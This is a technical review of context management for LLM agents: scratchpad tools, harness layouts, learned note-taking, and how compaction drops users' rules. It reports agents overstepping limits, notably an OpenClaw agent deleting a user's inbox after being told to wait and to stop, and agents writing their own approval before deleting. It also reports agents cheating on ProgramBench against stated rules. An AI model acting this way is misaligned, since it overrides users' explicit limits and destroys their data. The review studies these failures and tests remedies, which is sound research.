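Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, a "think" tool that only gave it a place to write. After receiving a result, the model could use the tool to consider whether it had the information it needed and whether its next action complied with policy. On simulated airline customer service with complicated rules, success rose from 37% to 57% when the prompt also included examples of how to reason about requests. Without those examples, the tool helped less. In a retail version with simpler rules, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%, and on a set of software problems it added 1.6 percentage points.

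The tool retrieved no information and made the context longer, so the gain came from the extra computation, the examples, or having the relevant conclusions nearby in the context. The scores don't separate rule violations from other failures. Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in extended thinking in most cases.

If the main benefit is computation, old reasoning should be fairly safe to delete. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), deleting coding agents' past reasoning generally didn't reduce the number of tasks they solved, while deleting tool output could do more damage. The MD5 experiment, by contrast, relied on keeping the reasoning. This may be because a coding agent can recover much of its progress by looking at the files it has changed, whereas the intermediate values of a long calculation may exist only in the context.

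### A layout with current notices last

Some of what an agent needs to know doesn't appear in any tool result. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from a team at Huawei, describes a harness for agents that operate desktop programs by looking at screenshots. The harness counts things that the screen doesn't show, such as edits since the last save, and reports them to the model. Its context has a fixed order:

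| Position | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| System message | General rules, facts about the computer, guides to the programs | Stays the same |
| First user message | The user's request and a briefing | Stays the same |
| History | Actions and their results | Grows, but only the last three screenshots remain |
| End | Actions left, a copy of the briefing, any warnings | The harness rewrites it for every call |

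The briefing comes from a read-only check before the task begins. It lists relevant rules from the program guides, what the check found on the computer, and whether the task seems possible. The harness replaces each quoted rule with the full paragraph it came from, because a short quotation can leave out the condition under which the rule applies. For example, a rule against editing an image with other programs may apply only if the user asked for a particular image editor.

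The harness warns about unsaved work after six edits in one window without a save. It then resets the counter, so an ignored warning returns only after six more edits. This avoids the constant repetition that can make reminders harmful. The counter can be wrong because it detects saves made with a keyboard shortcut but not those made through a menu. The harness separately counts how often the same action fails in the same way. After three failures it advises a different approach, and after six it refuses to run that action again.

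With Claude Opus 5, this agent scored 93.5% on 361 desktop tasks, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent on the same model. Several features besides the layout could account for the gap. To isolate the effect of context management, the team turned off the notices and the handling of repeated failures on 93 tasks that involved several programs. They also changed the number of screenshots:

| Version | Screenshots kept | Score | Runs that used all 100 actions |
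|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 3 | 89.5% | 2 |
| No notices or failure handling | 1 | 82.9% | 7 |
| No notices or failure handling | All | 84.0% | 3 |

The losses of 6.6 and 5.5 points could mean that the notices help, or that three screenshots work better than one or all of them. A single screenshot leaves out the window the agent has just left, while the full set includes many outdated views. A version with three screenshots and no notices would have helped separate these explanations, but the team didn't run one. Each version also ran only once, and the team says differences of one or two tasks can be due to chance.

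*SKILL.state* (2026) goes further and removes the history. At each step, the model sees only fixed instructions, a structured record of the current state, and the latest observation. The harness checks each proposed change to the record before accepting it. Removing the history keeps outdated text out of the context, but the agent can use an earlier result only if the record includes it.

### Learning what to write down

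*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaCoM, a system in which a small second model learns to decide what an agent's context should contain, instead of following a format chosen in advance. It can rewrite, merge or delete any message before the agent's next step. Reinforcement learning rewards this model mainly when the agent gives a correct final answer, while the agent itself doesn't change.

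The table shows average accuracy over three runs on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the search test with a fixed collection of documents. The summarizing manager is a second model that had the same kind of training but can only summarize.

| Agent | No manager | Summarizing manager | AdaCoM before training | AdaCoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 32.2% | 21.1% | 36.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 33.8% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
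| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 26.4% | 21.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 25.1% | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Average | 24.2% | 29.4% | 22.0% | 33.6% |

Without being told what to record, AdaCoM often kept a short message directly after the user's question in successful runs, listing the answer's requirements, useful evidence, rejected candidates and failed searches. With AdaCoM, three of the agents gave fewer wrong answers and gave up early less often. In failed runs without a manager, these agents often settled on a candidate that met only some of the requirements. Kimi-K2's main problem was repetition, which made up 42.6% of its tool calls, and it ran out of steps much less often with AdaCoM.

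Extra computation alone can't explain the improvement, because AdaCoM's untrained version also made an additional model call at every step and lowered the average score. A shorter context probably accounts for much of the gain, since the summarizing manager achieved a little over half of it. The remaining gain suggests that the choice of what to keep matters too. AdaCoM left an average of about 1,900 tokens in DeepSeek-V3's context but 7,000 in GLM-4.5-Air's, and GLM was the one agent that got worse with summaries. The position of the notes probably matters little in contexts this short.

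The requirements that AdaCoM preserved were conditions on the correct answer, not limits on how the agent could search for it. The results are therefore evidence about task failure and don't show whether learned notes would preserve a rule such as "ask before deleting".

### Why failing runs reset more often

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent tools to manage its own notes. One tool records the plan, progress and verified facts. Another removes everything from the context except the system prompt, the question and the notes. With these tools and no special training, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 BrowseComp questions. Qwen2.5-7B did worse because it often failed to call the tools correctly.

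Training helped much more. Qwen3-8B scored 19.4% on GAIA without the tools, 20.4% with them, and 42.8% after training, while using 87% fewer input tokens than it had without the tools. It averaged only 0.21 resets per run, so clearing the context can't be the main cause. Writing better notes may have helped, but the training also taught the model to search and use tools. The effect of the notes is unknown without a comparison to a model that had similar training but no notes.

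Failed runs reset the context about twice as often as successful ones, both before training (4.80 times per run compared with 2.05) and after it (0.28 compared with 0.12). The same pattern could appear even if resets had no effect on success, so it doesn't show that they cause failure. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an 80% success rate and one reset per run, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate and five resets. Successful runs would then average 1.8 resets and failed runs 4.2, because most failures come from hard questions.

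Zhu and colleagues also interpret resets as a symptom of difficulty. A struggling agent collects more useless results, and its instructions tell it to reset when the context becomes cluttered. A better test would allow resets in some attempts at a question and forbid them in others.

Resets can still cause harm if the notes are wrong. The researchers altered notes in runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they changed a fact midway through a run, the agent often noticed, though they don't report detection rates, because the search results that contradicted it were still in the context. When they changed a fact from before a reset, the agent never recovered, because the reset had removed the evidence. Similarly, an agent with a wrong running total can't check it against invoices that are no longer in its context. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer to the source with each fact so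 that the agent can check it again, but they haven't tested this.

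## What is lost when old context is replaced by a summary

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted many emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a person's email, calendar and other accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway and continued after she twice told it to stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. Goldman (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the number in the hundreds.

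*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the harness compacted the context to make room, and the instruction to wait apparently disappeared. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said it did. Her question had brought the instruction up again, so the answer doesn't show that the instruction had survived compaction.

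### An experiment based on the incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a mailbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. Their agent used the open model gpt-oss-120b and could list, read, delete and send emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. Only that instruction prevented it from deleting emails. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it with OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

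| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

These 100 sessions come from only 20 runs. The researchers continued each run five times from the same summary, with a different phrase each time. The first row therefore amounts to no deletions in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

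The link between email deletions and the rule's absence from the summary is still fairly clear. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries omitted it (37%).

Restating the rule more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but some sessions still had them. In some cases, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In others, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The summaries may have contributed. In one that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the task had changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so a restated rule would have contradicted the agent's apparent goal.

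### How compaction works

Harnesses differ in the details, but most follow the same steps:

1. **Trigger.** The harness compares the length of the context with a threshold, usually a fixed share of the context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the typical share at 90–95%.
2. **Summary.** The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary. This request comes after the history, at the end of the context.
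3. **Text kept verbatim.** The system prompt normally stays as it is. Some harnesses also keep the most recent turns or the files the agent is working on.
4. **Restart.** The harness starts a new context with the preserved text, the summary and an instruction to continue. The agent can no longer read the rest of its history.

Anthropic's default summarization prompt instructs the model to include anything that would help to continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps, but doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt, which comes from a coding agent called Pi, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, but that section didn't prevent the losses in the inbox experiment.

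In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced. Longer histories didn't lead to much longer summaries. With one model and prompt, a 10,000-token history produced a 672-token summary, and a 100,000-token history produced an 857-token one. In the longer history, a user's rule therefore competes with ten times as much material for about the same space.

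Whether a rule gets summarized depends on where it entered the context. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels, then compacted the history. Compaction left the system message alone, and rules there were as effective as before. The violation rate rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in a memory entry, and 33 for rules in a tool result.

### How many rules survive one summary

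Wang and colleagues then tested whether compaction preserved 15 rules, such as "use metric, not imperial" and a rule that the agent must show a draft before sending a message. They added one rule at a time to the user's first message in three kinds of histories: agents using tools, agents researching a question on the web, and people chatting with a chatbot. Each kind had 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4-mini, which has a larger context window, they used fewer but longer histories of about 220,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted context still contained the rule.

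On average, only 17% of the rules survived. The table shows some of the results behind that figure:

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
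| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

Individual agents differed widely from the average. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% of the rules across its six combinations of prompt and history, while the other methods kept about 6%. The prompt also had a large effect, though not always in the same direction. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule in the research histories but almost none in the chats.

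The chat histories are the least realistic. To make each one long enough, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. The tool-use histories each combined about seven runs. But the 100,000-token research histories were single, continuous runs, and the open models still lost at least 80% of the rules in them.

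A further test used 126 rules that people had written in real software issues, and the runs of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a rule as they worked.

Errors by the judge probably don't account for much of the loss. The judge agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both labeled, and with a second model on 98.5% of 1,985.

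To find out how the losses affect behavior, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a request after each history and let it respond freely or call a tool. They used six rules for which a violation would be visible in the response:

| What the model received | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| The full history without the rule | 28% |
| The full history with the rule | 73% |
| The compacted history | 32% |
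| The compacted history with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all the benefit of stating the rule. But even with the full history, the model broke the rule in about a quarter of its responses. Long contexts and lossy summaries are therefore separate problems, and putting the rule after the summary addresses both.

### Later rules survive better

A rule was more likely to survive if the user stated it later. This differs from the U-shaped curve in tests where models look up a fact. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, the figures on the tool-use histories were:

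| Length of history | Rule in the first user message | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| 50,000 tokens | 59% | 70% | 81% |

Shortening the history improved retention of early rules but not late ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that request but leaves a late one where it was. If shorter histories helped only by leaving more room in the summary, retention of late rules should have improved too.

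This puts standing rules at particular risk, since users tend to state them at the start. Compacting earlier may not help much. An agent that compacts every 50,000 tokens makes two summaries in the time an agent that compacts every 100,000 makes one. If an early rule has a 59% chance of surviving each of the two summaries, it has about a 35% chance of surviving both, almost the same as the 36% for a single summary at 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so this tradeoff is untested.

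Users can make a rule more likely to survive summarization by stating it more forcefully or repeating it, though neither approach made retention reliable. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt kept 9% of plainly worded rules, 22% of those introduced as "an important constraint", 19% of those said to apply for the rest of the session, and 24% of those with both phrasings. Repetition helped mostly over the first ten repetitions, with no further gain after about 30.

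### Task scores mostly hold up

Salle and colleagues used stronger models and longer tasks to test whether the information lost in summaries makes agents fail more often. Their agents used a coding harness called OpenCode to reproduce the results of research papers (PaperBench), rebuild command-line programs without access to their source code (ProgramBench), and train small language models (PostTrainBench).

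The researchers first varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6, which compacted less often, also had similar scores across thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

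They then compared an ordinary summary with four other methods at the 160,000-token threshold. These are the PaperBench results:

| Method | What the harness does | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning tool results | Replaces older tool results with a placeholder and summarizes when necessary | Little change |
| Saving history to disk | Writes the full history to a file and gives its location in the summary | Little change for two models; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.24 |
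| Discarding reasoning | Deletes the agent's older reasoning before summarizing | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; no drop for the others |
| Using a smaller summarizer | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | GPT-5.3-Codex lost 0.20 (down to 0.18) and GPT-5.4 lost 0.16 (down to 0.43); little change for Claude Opus 4.6 |

No method clearly beat the ordinary summary on any of the three benchmarks. But the comparison could detect only large differences, because it used three research papers and two runs per paper. PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

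Saving the history to disk prevents permanent loss, but it helps little on these tasks because the goal is fixed and the agent's work is already in files that it can reopen. The saved history is mainly useful for recovering things that exist nowhere else, such as an instruction, and the agent will look there only if it realizes that something is missing.

### Removing tool results instead of summarizing

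*Observation masking* replaces each tool result older than a fixed number of turns with a short placeholder. It keeps the agent's actions and reasoning and the user's original request, so it can't remove a rule in that request. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents solved as many software problems with masking as with summarization, at lower cost. The runs in that study were much shorter than those in Salle and colleagues' own experiments.

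Masking works because tool results make up most of an agent's context and the agent can often obtain them again. On a long enough task, however, the remaining text also fills the window, so the pruning method in the table combines masking with summarization. It keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results, clears older ones if that would free at least 20,000 tokens, and summarizes the context if it is still too long. This can postpone the first summary, but a rule in the user's request may be lost once the harness writes one.

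### When the harness fails to produce a summary

Compaction can also fail outright. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. In one training run, the requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history.

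The agents began to repeat work they had already finished. Their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time. The problem was easy to miss because the training run still produced trajectories and rewards. Yang and colleagues point out that turns can also increase because an agent is doing more useful work. They recommend checking what information the agent retains after each compaction before changing the reward to discourage long runs.

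A harness can detect this kind of failure by recording whether each summary succeeded, but it is harder to detect a successful summary that omits an important rule.

### Rules disappear while the work continues

The ProgramBench tasks came with three rules against cheating. The agent had to write an original program, couldn't copy the existing one, and couldn't use the internet. These rules were in the user's first message, so after a compaction the agent could read them only if the summary repeated them. OpenCode's summary prompt includes an instruction to state constraints that should persist.

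Salle and colleagues found that, on average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each new summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that has disappeared is unlikely to return unless the user repeats it.

The number of omitted rules varied widely by model. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and 80% of them omitted all three. The average was 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT models compacted most often and wrote most of the later summaries, which may explain part of the rise in the overall average.

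A language model judged which rules were present in the summaries. A human checked 110 of the summaries, and in most of the disagreements the model had counted a rule as present when the human had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger than measured.

Benchmark tasks have only a few fixed rules, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and to check whether the next summary included each one. The summaries included 81% of the instructions. They omitted 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or change.

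Summaries tend to record progress and leave out limits on the agent's behavior (Section 1). Salle and colleagues add that an agent can often recover a feature request from its own files, but not a rule about how to behave, such as "don't touch the database".

The average retention of 81% is much higher than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The 81% comes from Claude Code sessions, with different models and prompts, in which the instructions were part of the work, whereas Wang and colleagues added theirs to a finished history. The figure also depends somewhat on which model judges retention. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but process rules and prohibitions were still lost much more often than feature requests.

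### What repeated summaries do to a rule

Even an 81% survival rate is low for an agent that compacts its context many times. If each summary had the same chance of keeping a rule, regardless of what happened before, 0.81⁵ or 35% of rules would survive five summaries. The same calculation for each kind of instruction gives:

| Kind of instruction | One summary | Five summaries | Ten summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
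| What to build | 94% | 73% | 53% |
| All instructions | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| How to work | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| What not to do or change | 63% | 10% | 1% |

In practice, losses probably slow down over time. On ProgramBench, the first summary kept 69% of the rules on average. If each later summary kept 69% of the remaining rules, less than 3% would be left after ten summaries, but the tenth summary still contained 36%. Some rules are easier to preserve than others, and a rule that one summary lists clearly is easier for the next one to copy. The table is therefore more useful as a warning about rules that users state once than as a forecast.

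Chen tested repeated compaction and found that the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. The experiment used very short summaries, which tend to lose rules faster.

### Whether a lost rule leads to a violation

A missing rule causes harm only if the agent would otherwise have obeyed it and has an occasion to break it. Chen's experiments created such an occasion by giving seven models a rule, then some unrelated work, then a request to do something the rule prohibited. A program checked the resulting tool call, so the violation rates don't depend on a model's judgment.

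With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% when the models had never received the rule. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0% for GLM-5.1. Each of these figures comes from 27 attempts.

Violations rose by 50 points for ordinary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that many models refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Training gives a model some protection against obviously harmful actions, but it can't teach the model a particular user's preferences.

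Chen also edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it had the full history. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of attempts, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to 0%. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the violations, at least in this artificial setting, where the full history was only 5,900 tokens long and the prohibited request came directly after the summary.

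The evidence from longer, more realistic runs is weaker. Salle and colleagues state in their main discussion that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Their more detailed analysis supports this for only one of the three models:

| Model | Runs that broke a rule | First violation before any compaction | First violation after the summary lost that rule |
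|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 |

When the GPT models cheated, the relevant rule had usually disappeared from their summaries. But the summaries omitted most rules most of the time, so the rule would often have been missing even if its absence had no effect on cheating.

A better test is to compare rules that a summary kept with rules that it omitted. Salle and colleagues did this for 60 runs with no violations before the first compaction. Agents broke 0.6% of the omitted rules before the next compaction or the end of the run, compared with 0.3% of the kept rules. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 omitted instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

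These results don't contradict Chen's. An agent that rebuilds a program may rarely have reason to use the internet, whereas Chen's agents always received a prohibited request. For the same reason, a low violation rate in everyday work is weak evidence that an agent will follow a rule that matters only occasionally, such as a ban on emailing customers.

### The model that writes the summary

A harness can use one model to act and another to summarize. Chen tested every combination of three models on the company rules, with 15 attempts each. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule:

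| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 seemed reliable when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the attempts when it used another model's. Chen concludes that the summarizer determines the outcome, not the agent. But the agent seems to matter too, since violation rates in the first row ranged from 33% to 93% with the same summarizer. Still, switching to GLM-5.1's summaries reduced violations for every agent.

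A developer who wants to save money by summarizing with a cheaper model should therefore test whether the summaries reduce task performance and whether they omit the user's rules. Claude Haiku's summaries lowered the two GPT models' scores on PaperBench but not Claude Opus's, and a summary that is good enough for the task may still leave out those rules.

The choice of summarizer also limits how far these numbers apply to current agents. Wang and colleagues used mainly open models, and their inbox agent used one from 2025. Salle and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and none of the three studies includes the newest flagship models. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, which would fit the small losses they found with Claude Opus 4.6. But age alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as many rules as Claude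 Opus 4.6.

### Keeping the rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarizer to preserve every rule. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to the Anthropic prompt, retention on the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, but most of the rules still disappeared.

A separate list of rules worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds to the list any instructions that should continue to apply. It also reads the agent's previous message, to interpret phrases such as "do that from now on", and the existing list, to avoid adding the same rule twice. After each compaction, the harness adds the list to the end of the summary.

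| History | Rules in the summary | Rules in the separate list | Compliance with summary only | Compliance with summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 12% | 94% | 54% | 96% |
| Research | 5% | 95% | 54% | 96% |
| Chat | 1% | 90% | 54% | 93% |

In this test, the model chose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it, so random guessing would score 50%. The list added at most 13 seconds of processing per 100,000 tokens because the small model read only the user's messages and skipped the tool results.

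The list also has an advantage over a better summary because the harness stores it separately and copies it unchanged. Once the small model has recognized a rule, the rule doesn't risk being dropped at every compaction. Errors happen mainly when a rule first appears. The small model missed about 12% of rules about actions, a higher share than for any other type, and breaking these rules often has the most serious consequences.

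Rules also change, so if a user first forbids the agent to delete anything and later approves a particular deletion, the list needs to include both the ban and the exception. The method Wang and colleagues describe adds new rules but has no separate step for removing old ones. It also uses only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opened with a tool.

Chen tested a similar method, called *constraint pinning*, in which the harness inserts the exact text of the rules after every compaction. It reduced ordinary violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16 on the list. Pinning also didn't make the agents refuse more often than necessary. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as purchases below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted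 history. However, the harness needs a rule it can quote, so pinning can't protect a preference that the user only implied.

Re-inserting the rule was less effective in the inbox experiment, where 13 of 100 sessions still ended with unauthorized deletions. The harness restated the rule only once, and the agent then worked through many more emails, which soon separated the rule from the agent's next decision. Chen's agents needed to make only one tool call after the reminder. A list that the harness moved to the end of the context at every step might work better, though constant repetition can have side effects.

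The mailbox in Wang and colleagues' experiment also carried out every deletion immediately. If the deletion tool had required the user's approval, the agent could not have deleted any emails on its own, even after losing the rule.

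## Splitting a task across separate contexts

An agent has less history to summarize if most of the work never enters its main context. It can open a fresh context for a subtask, do the searching or testing there, and bring back only the result. Suppose a task has ten subtasks that each take 30,000 tokens of tool calls and results. In a single context, they add up to 300,000 tokens. If each subtask has its own context and returns a 500-token report, the main context grows by 5,000 tokens plus the instructions for each subtask.

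The report is a kind of summary, but the agent writes it when a subtask ends rather than when the context window fills up. The main context also keeps the user's original instructions word for word. However, the main agent can't see anything the report leaves out, and in many systems the subtask's context contains only what the main agent chose to put there.

### One agent that branches and returns

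Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave an agent two extra tools:

1. *Branch* takes a detailed instruction for a subtask. The agent then works on that subtask in a temporary extension of its context.
2. *Return* takes a message about the outcome. The harness removes every step since the branch began and adds the message to the main thread.

A branch starts with everything in the main thread, so the agent can still read the user's rules while it works on a subtask. In one run, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

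Rewarding the agent only for correct results didn't teach it to branch well. It left long tool results in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. The researchers therefore added penalties for both habits and for failed tool calls. They tested the method with the model Seed-OSS-36B on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

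| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus, before and after training | Tool calls after training | SWE-bench Verified, before and after training | Tool calls after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32,000 | 28.6%, 44.6% | 5.5 | 43.6%, 48.0% | 27.8 |
| Full history | 327,000 | 47.8%, 54.0% | 10.2 | 55.2%, 57.4% | 55.4 |
| Summaries | 32,000, up to 10 times | 38.6%, 52.7% | 18.0 | 48.8%, 55.0% | 74.9 |
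| Branches, ordinary reward | 32,000, up to 10 times | 42.0%, 56.7% | 16.0 | 49.2%, 56.4% | 79.5 |
| Branches, reward with penalties | 32,000, up to 10 times | 42.0%, 62.0% | 19.2 | 49.2%, 58.0% | 96.5 |

Before training, branching did worse than keeping the full history in a large window. After training with the penalties, it led by 8 points on the search questions. Both agents had the same token limit, but the branching agent did more work, making nearly twice as many tool calls. When trained with the ordinary reward instead, it led by 2.7 points, or four questions. On the software issues, even the best version led by only three issues out of 500.

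Some of the extra searching may be a benefit of the short context, since the search agents in Section 3 also kept going longer after the harness deleted old results. Branching helped more when Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 questions into one task. The agent then opened an average of 32.6 branches, although no training task had allowed more than 10.

### Folding in hindsight

The agent in *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names a range of past steps with each tool call and writes a summary to replace them, without announcing a subtask in advance. The range can be just the latest step or a long series of steps that turned out to belong together. In one run, the agent replaced eleven steps of fruitless searching with the conclusion that this direction was a dead end, then tried different searches.

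Leaving older summaries unchanged avoids the losses that build up when a model repeatedly rewrites a summary of the whole history (Section 6). The agent can still lose a detail when it first condenses a step, because it does so almost immediately, often before it can know what will matter. The user's question stays in the context verbatim, so folding never removes a rule stated there.

AgentFold's context grew from about 3,500 to 7,000 tokens over 100 turns, 92% less than with the full history. Built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, above the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 (30.0%) and o4-mini (28.3%) but below o3 (49.7%). These baselines differ from AgentFold in model and training as well as context, so the scores don't measure how much folding contributed. In a more informative test, which varied the turn limit, GLM-4.5 kept its full history and stopped improving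 after 64 turns as its context filled up, while AgentFold continued to improve up to 256 turns.

### An input that the model reads through code

Both of those agents start with a short question and accumulate text as they work. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, deal with an input that is already too long to read. Their harness works as follows:

1. It stores the entire input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only a description of it, such as its length and opening words.
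2. The model writes code to examine the variable, for instance to search for a name or split the text into lines.
3. The code can also call a language model on each piece, inside a loop, and store the answers in new variables.
4. The harness runs the code and shows the main model a shortened version of whatever it prints.
5. The cycle repeats until the code puts a final answer in a designated variable.

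Because a program makes the calls, the main model can start thousands of them without writing out each request. At a recursion depth of 1, the calls go to an ordinary model. At greater depths, the called model can also store its input as a variable and make further calls.

The researchers compared this method with several others, using GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. In this version of BrowseComp-Plus, each question came with 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 queries that require the model to consider nearly every *pair* of entries. Its score combines how many of the correct items the answer includes with how many of the answer's items are correct.

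| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarizing agent | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Input as a variable, no model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursion depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursion depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

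The summarizing agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where inputs run to millions of tokens, but 0.1 on a task that requires checking every pair of entries in a list, even though that input would fill only about an eighth of GPT-5's window. A BrowseComp-Plus answer depends on a handful of documents, so a summary can leave out nearly everything else. A list of 500 entries has 124,750 pairs, and no short summary can preserve the information needed to check them all.

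However, lossy summaries probably didn't cause the summarizing agent's score of 0.1. GPT-5 alone got the same score with the full list, and the agent compacts its context only as it fills up, so it may never have summarized anything. The task seems too hard for any model to answer in one pass. Code can go through the pairs systematically, which would explain the score of 43.9 achieved without model calls. Model calls then help with what code can't do, such as judging what kind of question an entry contains.

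OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive method on BrowseComp-Plus once the documents were in a file. Keeping the input outside the context therefore seems to matter more than having the model call itself when the task is to find a few facts in a huge collection.

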